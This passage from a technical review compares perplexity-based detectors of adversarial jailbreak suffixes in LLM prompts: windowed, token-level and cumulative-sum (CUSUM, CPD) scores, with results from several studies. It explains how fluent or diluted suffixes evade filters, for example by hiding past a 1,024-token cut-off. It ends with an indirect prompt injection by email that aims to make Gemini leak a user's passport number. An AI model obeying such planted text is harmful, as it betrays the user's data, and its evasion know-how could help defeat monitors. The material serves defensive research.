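The distribution of surprisals is also far from normal. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a few have surprisals of 10 nats or more. Averaging brings the distribution closer to normal, but a short window has too few tokens for this to help much. One rare surname at 15 nats, among neighbours that average 3, gives a 10-token window a mean of 4.2 nats and a 3-token window a mean of 7. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) shows in theory that a common rule for adjusting the threshold to the window's length is valid only for normal errors. It proposes a more robust rule, which sets a higher threshold for short windows. Real harmless text is therefore likely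 to raise the threshold most for the shortest fragments.

### The first test of a windowed filter

Jain and colleagues introduced the windowed filter in 2023 together with their whole-text filter. The windowed filter cuts a prompt into separate 10-token windows and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set that threshold to the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench, the same list of plainly worded harmful requests they used for the whole-text filter.

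They tested both filters on GCG attacks with 20-token suffixes, using five chat models of six or seven billion parameters. The windowed filter caught every attack. The whole-text filter missed only 1 per cent of attacks on one model and none on the others.

The mixture formula predicts this near-perfect tie for short prompts. AdvBench requests are single sentences, so a 20-token suffix makes up a large part of the text. With a 20-token request and the running example's surprisals, whole-text perplexity is still 403. Jain and colleagues did not add filler or place the suffix in a longer document, so their experiment did not test whether windows solve the dilution problem.

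The filters differed when the optimiser was also set to keep perplexity low. At a moderate weight on fluency, almost all attacks passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20 per cent passed the windowed one. The attacks were weak at that weight, but this is still the study's best evidence for windows, because the windowed filter caught strings that the whole-text average missed in prompts of the same short length.

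Jain and colleagues then varied the length of the fragment, keeping the weight on fluency the same:

| Length of optimised string (tokens) | Share passing the 10-token windowed filter | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 32% |
| 10 | 32% | 52% |
| 5 | 27% | 34% |

Shorter strings passed more often than the 20-token ones, as expected from alignment and window length. By the same reasoning, 5-token strings should have passed more often than 10-token ones, but they did not. The attack experiments used 100 test prompts, so a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. Shorter strings may also be harder to make fluent, since the optimiser has fewer tokens to work with.

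Among window lengths of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, 10 worked best on average over the three string lengths. Jain and colleagues stress that the filter's success depends heavily on both window length and string length. Later detectors have reused the value of 10, but it was the best compromise for one optimiser and three string lengths, and there is no strong reason to expect it to be best elsewhere.

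Their threshold rule also works poorly on long texts. AdvBench has 520 requests, so if each fills two windows, the threshold is the highest of about 1,040 values. A harmless 2,000-token document has 200 windows, and if these resembled AdvBench's, there would be a 16 per cent chance that at least one exceeded the threshold. Even on short everyday instructions, the windowed filter flagged slightly more than the whole-text filter did.

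### A windowed filter for product listings

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to longer texts in *SCI-Defense*. Their system protects search services that use a language model to rank products or web pages, where sellers may add text to their listings to move up. Its main component is a language model that screens for manipulative persuasion, and a windowed perplexity check also screens for unnatural strings. They chose windows so that a long, natural description would not dilute a short string's effect on the score.

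The check uses GPT-2 to score each token given the text before it. It averages the surprisals in separate 10-token windows and flags a listing if any window has a perplexity above 20,000, which is a mean surprisal of 9.9 nats. This threshold is so high that the fragment in the running example would probably pass. Yu and colleagues chose it together with the thresholds of their other checks, to detect as many attacks as possible with a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent. The attacks they used to choose the thresholds were fluent, so a lower perplexity threshold would have produced more false alarms with little gain in detection.

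They then tried the check on 1,776 strings released with StealthRank, an attack method from 2025 that optimises for fluency as well as rank. Each string followed a product description. With the threshold unchanged, the check caught 22 per cent of the strings, and the rate varied from 8 to 40 per cent depending on the model used to create them. It also flagged one of 429 honest descriptions (0.23 per cent).

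Much of the weak detection comes from the threshold. The AUROC was 0.92, so the windowed score ranked manipulated listings above honest ones most of the time. On this collection, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a threshold of about 8,757 would have caught between 23 and 63 per cent of the strings, again depending on the source model. Yu and colleagues point out that nobody could have used this threshold in practice, because they derived it from the test data. They conclude that unnatural strings need a threshold calibrated on the kind of text the detector will receive.

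This experiment is closer to the dilution problem than Jain and colleagues' experiment, because the strings appeared next to ordinary product text. But Yu and colleagues did not report a whole-text score for the same listings, so we can't tell how much of the detection is due to the windows. A windowed filter set for a false positive rate of about 1 per cent caught only 3 to 5 per cent of attacks that used fluent persuasive text.

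The check also reads only the first 1,024 tokens, which is GPT-2's limit. Of the 1,152 persuasive attack texts in the main experiment, 457 reached that limit. A fragment after the cut-off gets no score, so a long enough description in front of it hides it, whatever the window length. Yu and colleagues recommend scoring long texts in overlapping segments, which would fix this but require more runs of a small model.

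### Cutting at sentence boundaries

A detector can divide text at sentence or phrase boundaries instead of counting tokens. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) do this in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, using a segmentation model that finds the boundaries even without punctuation. A second model, a version of the small language model BERT, then classifies each segment as ordinary text or part of an optimised suffix, and the system deletes suspicious segments before the main model receives the prompt. The classifier learned from known attack strings and doesn't use perplexity, so the results apply to this way of dividing text, not to windowed perplexity.

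Splitting text at natural boundaries has an advantage over splitting it at fixed ones, because the join between a readable request and a string of gibberish often looks like the end of a sentence. When the segmenter finds the join, it puts gibberish of any length in its own segment. On test data, the classifier reached an F1 of 98.4 per cent for single segments.

Removing the whole fragment was harder. The system deleted the entire suffix in 76.4 per cent of cases, and in 2.9 per cent it deleted the request as well. Sometimes the segmenter misplaced the boundary and left part of the suffix attached to the request. A misplaced boundary would again dilute a perplexity score. If a 20-token fragment shared a segment with a 20-token sentence, the segment would average 6 nats. Segments of different lengths would also need different thresholds, because a three-word heading has a much noisier average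 than a long sentence.

Khachaturov and Mullins tested their system on 50 prompts with each of two attack variants designed to pass perplexity filters. The system cut the share of prompts for which at least one of 20 suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 from 80 to 18 per cent for one variant and from 78 to 16 per cent for the other. Local classification therefore still helped against these attacks, although the sample is small and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

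One default setting would cause trouble in longer documents. If the classifier flags a segment but not the ones on either side, the system treats the flag as a mistake and keeps the text. Khachaturov and Mullins justify this by observing that real suffixes rarely appear between long stretches of ordinary text, because the attack would then stop working. That may hold for suffixes at the end of a chat message, but a fragment in the middle of a web page or an email does have ordinary text on both sides. An operator screening such documents would have to turn the setting off and accept the false alarms it was meant to remove.

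## What do token-level and cumulative scores add?

A windowed score works best when the window is about as long as the fragment, but the operator doesn't know that length in advance. Scores based on single tokens need no window, and a running sum can cover a stretch of any length. Both use numbers the scoring model already produces in one pass over the text, so they add almost no computation.

### Maximum surprisal

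Maximum surprisal is the surprisal of the most surprising token in the text, which amounts to using a window of length one. Filler can't average it down, and a fragment can't be split across windows. However, one rare name can trigger an alarm, and the score can be the same whether the text contains one strange token or twenty in a row.

Ignoring the rest of the fragment matters most in long texts. In the running example, ordinary tokens average 3 nats with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the fragment's 20 tokens average 9 nats with the same standard deviation, and both distributions are normal. The fragment's highest token then averages about 14.6 nats. The highest ordinary token averages 11.2 nats in a text of 200 tokens, 13.3 in one of 2,000 and 15.1 in one of 20,000. Filler doesn't lower the fragment's highest score, but a long harmless text reaches a similar score without any fragment.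 Real surprisals have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so this probably happens at shorter lengths than these.

### Counting or averaging the most surprising tokens

A detector can base its score on several surprising tokens instead of one, for example by counting the tokens whose surprisal is above a cut-off or averaging the surprisal of the most surprising 5 per cent. One rare name then affects the score less.

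Averaging a fixed percentage of the most surprising tokens still dilutes the fragment somewhat in longer texts. The top 5 per cent of a 400-token text is 20 tokens, which could be exactly the fragment. In a 2,000-token text it is 100 tokens, so at least 80 of them come from the filler. Always averaging the top 20 tokens avoids this, but a long text has many surprising tokens even without the fragment. Under the same assumptions, the 20 most surprising tokens in a harmless 2,000-token text average about 11 nats, which is more than the fragment's mean of 9.

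Counting tokens above a threshold has a similar problem. About 2.3 per cent of ordinary tokens exceed 9 nats, so a text of 2,000 tokens contains about 45 of them, with a standard deviation of 6.6. The fragment adds about 9.5 more, a signal of 1.4 standard deviations. This is stronger than the whole-text mean's 0.9 but far weaker than the 8.9 from a matched window.

These scores lose so much because they ignore position. Ten surprising tokens in a row are much stronger evidence of a fragment than ten rare words spread over several pages. Tail scores make more sense when the strange tokens are scattered, since a window then contains only one or two of them.

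### Surprisal minus entropy

Some tokens are improbable only because many continuations were possible. After "I was born in a village called", a model should spread its probability over many names, so any name will have high surprisal. By contrast, almost any word except "York" would be strange in "New … City".

Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is the average surprisal the model expects at a position, before seeing the actual token:

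entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Subtracting entropy from a token's surprisal gives its difference from the average surprisal under the model's predictions. The table compares the two cases using invented probabilities. In one, 1,000 village names are equally likely. In the other, "York" has a probability of 0.99 and 100 other words share the remaining 0.01 equally.

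| | A village name | A wrong word in "New … City" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Surprisal (nats) | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Entropy (nats) | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Surprisal minus entropy (nats) | 0.0 | 9.1 |

The examples are adapted from *Oddballness* (Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2024), which proposes a different correction for the same problem. The score for a token with probability p is found by taking every more probable token and adding up the amounts by which their probabilities exceed p. The village name scores 0 and the wrong word 0.99, and no token can score above 1. A single extremely odd token therefore can't dominate a sum of these scores, but the sum also can't distinguish it from a very odd one.

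Graliński and colleagues tested their score on finding grammatical errors in learners' writing. With Mistral-7B, it beat raw probability on all six test sets, which covered five languages, by 1.0 to 5.3 points of F0.5 (a version of F1 that gives precision more weight). The best threshold for their score ranged only from 0.79 to 0.95 across the six sets, while the best threshold for raw probability varied by a factor of 50. That stability would help an operator who receives many kinds of text, but the study did not include attacks, and learners' errors are very different from optimised strings.

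*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the subtraction to attacks. It began as an attempt to reproduce Alon and Kamfonas's results with GPT-2, using GCG prompts of up to almost 2,000 tokens. Near 1,000 tokens, prompts with an optimised suffix became hard to distinguish from prompts with only the optimiser's placeholder. A simulation of dilution combined requests that had a perplexity of about 10 with 28-token suffixes that had a perplexity of about 25,000. It closely matched how perplexity fell with length in the shorter prompts.

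The post then defines a token score called S2, short for "surprise-surprise":

S2 = (surprisal − entropy) / ln(vocabulary size)

The division puts the score on a scale where 0 is ordinary and values near 1 are bizarre. In box plots of attack prompts, typical S2 values were about −0.2 for tokens in the readable request and 0.5 for tokens in the suffix. Surprisal on the same scale was about 0.4 for the request and 0.9 for the suffix, so subtracting entropy widened the gap from roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Typical entropy was about 0.6 in both parts, so most of the separation came from surprisal.

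The S2 results compare two parts of the same attack prompts, and the post reports no detection rate or false positive rate on separate harmless messages. The post describes S2 as promising but in need of validation on other models and kinds of text.

Subtracting entropy corrects for the expected surprisal but not for how much surprisal normally varies at a position. *LA-CPD* (2026), a method for finding where a document switches between human and machine authorship, corrects for both. For each sentence, it sums the differences between the actual and expected log-probabilities, then divides by the square root of their summed variances, so that sentences of different lengths and predictability can be compared. A detector of strange fragments could use the same formula to look for log-probabilities far below expectation.

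### Labelling every token

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, use neighbouring tokens to decide whether a surprising token is suspicious. A rare word among predictable ones is probably part of normal text, while one among other rare tokens may belong to an attack. Their method labels every token as normal or adversarial and searches for the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

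- A token labelled normal costs its surprisal under the scoring model.
- A token labelled adversarial costs ln N + µ, where N is the number of printable tokens. The term ln N is the surprisal of any token if an attack picks among the N tokens at random, and µ adjusts for how common the operator expects attacks to be.
- Each change of label between neighbouring tokens costs λ.

The λ term favours contiguous spans by penalising label changes. It has a plus sign in the cost in both the latest version of the paper, from February 2024, and the poster that Hu and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop. A minus sign would have rewarded label changes.

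If λ is zero, the method labels each token by its own surprisal. If λ is extremely large, all tokens get the same label, and the decision depends on the perplexity of the whole text. Useful values of λ lie between these extremes.

Hu and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. One finds the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. The other uses the same penalties to build a probabilistic graphical model, which gives each token a probability of being adversarial and the whole text a probability of containing an attack. Computing time for both grows in proportion to the length of the text. They exclude the first token from the comparison because it has no context and often caused false alarms.

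The probabilities are useful for ranking texts but easy to mistake for real error rates. For one attack prompt, the model calculated a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ that the prompt contained no adversarial text. That number depends on the assumption that attack tokens are random draws, which Hu and colleagues describe as a simplification.

The test covered 107 plain requests and 107 requests with GCG suffixes, with the smallest version of GPT-2 as the scoring model. Both variants of the method classified all 214 prompts correctly. For single tokens, the optimisation variant had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.94 with the default settings of λ = 20 and µ = −1. The graphical model did about equally well.

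Hu and colleagues then tried eight scoring models and searched for the best λ and µ for each. Token F1 rose to between 0.975 and 0.999, with the highest values for the Llama 2 models. They don't mention using separate data to choose the settings, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

The perfect classification of whole prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. The method raised no false alarms on 107 harmless texts, but its actual false positive rate could still be almost 3 per cent. The prompts were also short, and Jain and colleagues' whole-text filter caught nearly every GCG attack on similar prompts. Labelling tokens does locate the fragment, which a whole-text score can't do. But the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on a long document with a fragment in the middle.

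### Keeping a running sum

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It reads the text once from left to right and keeps a running total of how far each token lies above a baseline:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), starting from W₀ = 0

Zₜ is the standardised score of token t, its distance from the baseline in standard deviations. The slack k is subtracted at every step, so ordinary tokens lower the sum W. The sum can't fall below zero, however predictable the text is. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

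The running example has a baseline of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3, so Z = (surprisal − 3) / 3. A fragment token at 9 nats has a Z of 2. The usual choice of k is half the rise one wants to detect, which is 1 here. For normally distributed scores, each step then adds an amount proportional to the log-likelihood ratio, the standard measure of how strongly a token's score points to a fragment rather than ordinary text.

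The table applies this to ten invented tokens. Token 3 is a rare name in ordinary text, and tokens 6 to 9 are the fragment.

| Token | Surprisal (nats) | Z | Z − k | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 (name) | 12.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| 6 (fragment) | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 (fragment) | 10.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
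| 8 (fragment) | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 (fragment) | 10.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 3.5, the alarm comes at token 9. The name has the highest surprisal of the ten tokens, but it raises the sum only to 2.0, and the predictable words after it bring the sum back to zero. The last zero before the alarm is at token 5, so the detector correctly estimates that the fragment starts at token 6.

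CUSUM needs no window length, but choosing k involves a similar compromise. A fragment of any length tends to lower the sum if its average Z is below k. For example, 100 tokens with an average Z of 0.8 would give a 100-token window a signal of 8, but a CUSUM with k = 1 would probably miss them.

### The CPD detector

Alshaalan and Rodrigues use CUSUM in a detector called CPD Online, short for changepoint detection, which means finding where a sequence's statistical behaviour changes. It adds up entropy instead of surprisal. They argue that an attacker who wants fluent text has more plausible tokens to choose from where the model is uncertain, so optimised suffixes should often have raised entropy even if no single token looks strange.

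CPD's baseline is the median token entropy in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that precede every user message. The spread is the median distance from that baseline, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A few unusual tokens have little effect on either number. If the median were 2 nats and the median distance 1 nat, a user token with an entropy of 5 nats would have a Z of (5 − 2) / 1.48, or about 2.

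CPD then runs the recursion over the user's message, with k = 0 in the main experiments. The message's score is the highest value W reaches. When W reaches the threshold, the detector reports the token after the last zero as the start of the suffix, as in the worked example. If W has never returned to zero, it reports the first token of the message.

Entropy at a position depends only on the tokens before it, so the first token of a fragment can't affect the score until the next position. More importantly, CPD counts high entropy as evidence of an attack, while S2 subtracts it. If a fragment raises entropy, the subtraction removes part of the signal.

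The evidence on entropy is mixed. In the S2 plots, entropy under GPT-2 was about the same in requests and suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that the entropy sum under LLaMA-2-7B rose quickly once a GCG suffix began, and more slowly for fluent attacks. Both results may be right, because they come from different models and the first compares suffixes with requests, while the second compares them with a system prompt. In an ablation on LLaMA-2-7B, a CUSUM on surprisal detected attacks better than one on entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because its baseline can come from the system prompt, although system prompt tokens have surprisals too.

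### The sum behind both methods

CUSUM and the labelling method of Hu and colleagues look different but compare nearly the same quantity with a threshold. Writing out the recursion step by step shows that Wₜ is the largest sum of Z − k over any stretch of tokens ending at t, or zero if all those sums are negative. The highest W in the whole text is therefore the largest sum over any contiguous stretch:

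max W = max over all i ≤ j of [(Zᵢ − k) + … + (Zⱼ − k)], or 0 if every sum is negative

In the ten-token table, this stretch is tokens 6 to 9, with a sum of 4.0. Extending it back to include the name would lower the sum to 2.4, because the predictable words in between subtract more than the name adds.

For the labelling method, start with every token labelled normal and relabel one stretch in the middle as adversarial. Each token in the stretch saves its surprisal and costs ln N + µ. The two label changes cost 2λ. Relabelling therefore pays off if:

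sum over the stretch of (surprisal − ln N − µ) > 2λ

The left side is the sum that CUSUM computes, with surprisal in place of Z and a slack of ln N + µ, and 2λ is the threshold. If relabelling several separate stretches lowers the total that the labelling method minimises, relabelling at least one of them alone must also lower it. So, apart from stretches that touch the start or end of the text, the method flags something exactly when the peak of this CUSUM exceeds 2λ.

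An anomalous fragment is easier to detect at either end of the text because marking it takes one label change instead of two. With the default λ of 20, the tokens of a suffix must exceed the slack by a total of more than 20 nats, compared with more than 40 for a fragment in the middle. If each token exceeds the slack by 4 nats, detection takes 6 tokens at the end or 11 in the middle. The GCG strings in the test were all suffixes, so the lower threshold applied to all of them.

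Labelling the entire text adversarial requires no label change. When the readable request is short, mislabelling it can incur a smaller penalty than λ, the penalty for a boundary between request and suffix. This may explain why token precision was lower than recall with the default settings.

The slack also depends heavily on N, the number of tokens counted as printable. If N is 50,000, ln N is 10.8 nats, and the 9-nat fragment in the running example wouldn't look adversarial unless µ were below −1.8. If N is 100, ln N is only 4.6 nats. Hu and colleagues don't report N, so anyone reusing their default λ and µ should check N for their own tokeniser.

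Both methods resist filler because adding text around a fragment doesn't change the sum over the fragment itself, unless the filler makes the fragment's own tokens more predictable. The highest sum therefore can't fall below the fragment's original sum without that effect. Repeating the fragment makes later copies more predictable, but not the first.

### Long inputs

Filler can't lower a fragment's peak, but longer harmless texts have higher peaks. How fast these peaks rise with length depends on the drift, which is the average of Z − k in harmless text.

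The next table shows typical peaks in harmless text when the Z values are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last row gives the sum over the 20-token fragment in the running example.

| Length of harmless text (tokens) | k = 1 | k = 0 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 15 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 4.3 | 160 | 10,000 |
| Sum over the fragment | 20 | 40 | 50 |

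With k = 1, harmless text lowers the sum by an average of 1 per token. The peak grows only logarithmically with length, by about 1.2 for every tenfold increase. The fragment stands out at every length in the table.

With k = 0, there is no drift, but the peak still grows with the square root of the length because random fluctuations accumulate. At 2,000 tokens, the typical peak in harmless text is already higher than the sum over the fragment.

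With k = −0.5, harmless text raises the sum at every step, so the sum eventually crosses any threshold and causes a false alarm. Because the sum rarely returns to zero, it is roughly a total over the whole text. At a fixed length, it carries the same weak signal as whole-text perplexity.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried a slack of k = −0.5 and found that it gave the best F1 on all six of their models, while k = 0.5 gave the worst. They note that a negative slack is outside the standard use of CUSUM. The result makes sense for a single question followed by a suffix, which is too short for the sum to drift much, but it would be a poor guide to choosing k for web pages or long emails.

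Differences between documents also cause drift. A document whose tokens are half a nat more surprising than the baseline has an average Z of 0.17. With k = 0, that adds 333 to the sum over 2,000 tokens, more than eight times what the fragment contributes. With k = 1, the drift is still clearly negative. CPD has this problem whenever user messages have higher entropy than the system prompt. Its median baseline could make the drift worse, because a few very uncertain positions can raise the average entropy above the median.

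*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a different kind of running total, which limits false alarms regardless of the text's length. It monitors text as a model produces it, using a token score that rises with repetition and sudden uncertainty. It multiplies together factors of the form 1 + λ(a − µ₀), where a is the token's score, µ₀ is the harmless baseline and λ here controls how strongly each token counts. As long as the expected score of harmless text never exceeds µ₀, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For example, an alarm set at 100 would go off in at most 1 per cent of harmless texts.

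The guarantee holds only if the product never resets. In a long harmless text, the product tends to shrink towards zero, so dilution remains a problem because a fragment near the end would first have to offset that decline. In practice, *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* uses the logarithm of the product and stops it from falling below zero, as CUSUM does. This lets the detector respond to a late fragment, but each reset gives harmless text another chance to reach the threshold, so the limit on false alarms no longer holds for arbitrarily long texts.

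## How do the scores compare on the same inputs?

Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared whole-text perplexity, windowed perplexity, maximum surprisal and CPD (their running sum of token entropy) on the same prompts, half of them attacks. They chose harmless prompts with the same range of perplexities as fluent attacks, so whole-text perplexity can't separate the two groups and a detector has to use information that the average hides.

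### The benchmark

Each of the 1,012 attacks is a harmful request followed by an optimised suffix. The suffixes come from five attack programs: 312 from AdvPrompter, 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA, and 100 from BEAST. GCG optimises suffixes without regard to fluency, while AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST are designed to preserve it.

Half of the 1,012 harmless prompts come from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions for language models. Alshaalan and Rodrigues sorted the perplexities of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks into 70 bins and drew harmless prompts with the same distribution of perplexities, but the test includes the attacks from all five programs.

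They repeated the test using probabilities from six open models, with a new set of harmless prompts for each. The attacks stayed the same, so winning on all six models is weaker evidence than winning six independent tests. The windowed filter used separate windows of 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens, and a window of one token gave maximum surprisal. As described earlier, they set the thresholds by cross-validation, with F1 as the target.

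### Detection results

| Scoring model | Whole-text AUROC | Best window length (tokens) | Best window: F1 / AUROC | CPD: F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 15 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 10 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 10 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 1 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
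| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 10 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

Whole-text perplexity has an F1 of 0.67 on every model, the same as flagging every prompt. This follows from how Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how whole-text perplexity performs on ordinary traffic. The comparison shows that local scores can find attacks even when average perplexity doesn't distinguish them from harmless prompts.

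The best windows raise F1 by 0.07 to 0.16 above that floor, and CPD raises it by 0.10 to 0.18. CPD's lead over the best window averages 0.04. On four of the six models, the lead is smaller than the standard deviation of CPD's F1 across the five parts of the data. On Vicuna-7B, the two F1 scores are almost identical and maximum surprisal has the higher AUROC. However, the comparison slightly favours windows, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues used the test results to pick the best of five window lengths for each model.

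CPD on LLaMA-2-7B had an F1 of 0.82 but still flagged many harmless prompts. The F1 and the published breakdown of alarms together imply that it caught about 84 per cent of attacks and flagged about 22 per cent of harmless prompts. The 15-token window caught about as many attacks but flagged roughly 42 per cent of harmless prompts.

### Which window length works best?

Averaging the published results over the six models shows how little the window length matters up to 15 tokens:

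| Score | Mean F1 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum surprisal | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Window of 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Window of 10 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Window of 15 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Window of 20 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| CPD | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The 20-token window has the lowest F1 and AUROC of all the windows on every model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues explain that longer windows average the suffix together with the harmless text before it. Their windows don't overlap, so poor alignment with the suffix probably makes this worse.

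Maximum surprisal does unexpectedly well for a score based on a single token. Short prompts probably help it because they are less likely to contain a very rare word, so these results don't justify choosing a one-token window to screen longer documents.

### Accumulation matters more than the signal

CPD differs from the windowed filter in two ways: it accumulates scores along the text, and it uses entropy instead of surprisal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues separated the two effects on LLaMA-2-7B by testing all four combinations:

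| | Surprisal: F1 / AUROC | Entropy: F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 0.734 / 0.783 | 0.699 / 0.706 |
| Running sum (CUSUM) | 0.874 / 0.918 | 0.818 / 0.878 |

Accumulating the scores raises F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy, while switching from entropy to surprisal raises it by only 0.04 to 0.06. The best detector in the table is therefore a running sum of surprisal, not CPD, although this test covers only one model.

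Part of the gain from accumulation could come from prompt length. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the harmless prompts to the attacks on perplexity but not on length. With their standard slack of k = 0, longer texts tend to score higher even when harmless. Each attack adds a suffix to a request, so if the attacks are longer on average, CPD's results partly reflect length. The results for other values of k fit this explanation. Mean F1 is 0.85 with k = −0.5, which raises the scores of long texts most, and 0.77 with k = 0.5.

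Length is probably not the whole explanation. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues aligned the attacks at the start of the suffix, the typical sum rose after that point, while typical harmless prompts stayed below the threshold. A detector that only counts tokens would show how much length contributes, and it is a natural baseline given how much token counts helped Alon and Kamfonas in 2023.

### Harmless prompts with higher perplexity

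Alshaalan and Rodrigues also raised the perplexities of the harmless prompts to about two and three times those of the fluent attacks. At the higher level, the mean F1 of the best window fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while CPD's rose from 0.81 to 0.82. They retuned the thresholds for each set, so the test doesn't show what happens when traffic changes after calibration.

The gap was much wider in a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B with 724 attacks from three programs. The AUROC of the 15-token window fell from 0.81 to 0.67, and the threshold with the best F1 flagged 99 per cent of harmless prompts. CPD's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90. Alshaalan and Rodrigues argue that harmless prompts keep a steady level of entropy even when their perplexity is high. Length may also contribute, since harmless prompts with high perplexity are often short, which would lower their running sums.

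### Do the alarms point to the fragment?

A detector that locates the fragment lets an operator remove it and keep the rest of the message. For LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues recorded where each detector raised its alarms, using the threshold with the best F1. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all prompts that a detector flagged, including harmless ones, while the last column excludes harmless prompts.

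| Detector | Alarm only inside the suffix | Alarm starts before the suffix | Harmless prompt | Only inside, as a share of flagged attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD | 79.6 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 100 |
| Maximum surprisal | 46.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 76 |
| Window of 5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 37.4 | 63 |
| Window of 10 | 24.0 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 40 |
| Window of 15 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 33.7 | 58 |
| Window of 20 | 17.0 | 37.9 | 45.1 | 31 |

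Alshaalan and Rodrigues emphasise the first column, where CPD scores 79.6 per cent against 17 to 46 for the others. Much of that difference comes from false alarms on harmless prompts, which don't show how well a detector finds the suffix in an attack. The last column is a better measure of that, and CPD still leads clearly.

Even the last column understates how well windows locate the suffix. It counts an alarm as starting before the suffix if the window contains a single earlier token, which separate windows can rarely avoid. For every window length, at most 2 per cent of flagged prompts had alarms only before the suffix, so when an attack was flagged, at least one alarm nearly always overlapped the suffix.

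CPD's perfect score is also easier to achieve than it appears, because its alarm comes late. In the plots on Alshaalan and Rodrigues's conference poster, the threshold is 43.9 standard deviations. If the sum is at zero when a 20-token suffix begins, the suffix's tokens must average about 2.2 standard deviations above the baseline to reach that threshold. A short request before the suffix will seldom reach it on its own. The table shows where the alarm sounded, not how accurately CPD estimated the first token of the suffix.

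### Attacks from unseen programs

The next attack may come from a program that the operator has never seen. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated this by tuning the threshold without attacks from one program, then testing it on that program's attacks and the harmless prompts. They repeated this for each program and model.

CPD's advantage in F1 disappeared. With all five programs and k = 0, mean F1 was 0.47 for CPD and 0.48 for the best window. Results were similar with three or four programs, where windows led by about 0.02. CPD regained a lead of 0.02 to 0.03 with k = −0.5. Alshaalan and Rodrigues again chose the best window after seeing the results, this time separately for each model and program, so the comparison somewhat favors windows.

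These scores are below 0.67, the F1 from flagging everything in a balanced test, but these tests were not balanced. With 100 to 312 attacks against 1,012 harmless prompts, flagging everything gives an average F1 of about 0.28. Both detectors scored above that, so they still found attacks from unseen programs. Their AUROCs were similar, at about 0.9 in the runs with k = −0.5. How well they ranked attacks above harmless prompts held up better than CPD's lead at a particular threshold.

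### Screening for a slower classifier

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the scores to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which takes about half a second per prompt. Of the 17,297 prompts, 724 were attacks. CPD avoided 42 per cent of calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 34 per cent to the second, with no loss of F1. The best windows avoided 18 and 14 per cent, respectively.

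The harmless prompts in this test had about three times the perplexity of the attacks, and CPD does especially well under that condition. CPD also sent more than half of the harmless prompts to LLaMA Guard. That is acceptable for a first stage that saves computation, but a detector that blocked messages on its own would need a much higher threshold.

In all of these tests, the fragment is at the end of a user's message. The benchmark doesn't vary the amount of filler, place fragments in the middle of a text or include documents from a retrieval system. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave fragments at the beginning and attacks in retrieved text to future work. Some of their GCG suffixes were optimised to get past LLaMA Guard, but none were optimised against CPD.

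### Perplexity filters on emails to Gemini

Attackers can also plant instructions in an email and wait for a model to read it on the user's behalf. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity filters against such attacks on Google's Gemini models. The planted text was meant to make the model send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filters scored only the email, not the rest of the conversation.

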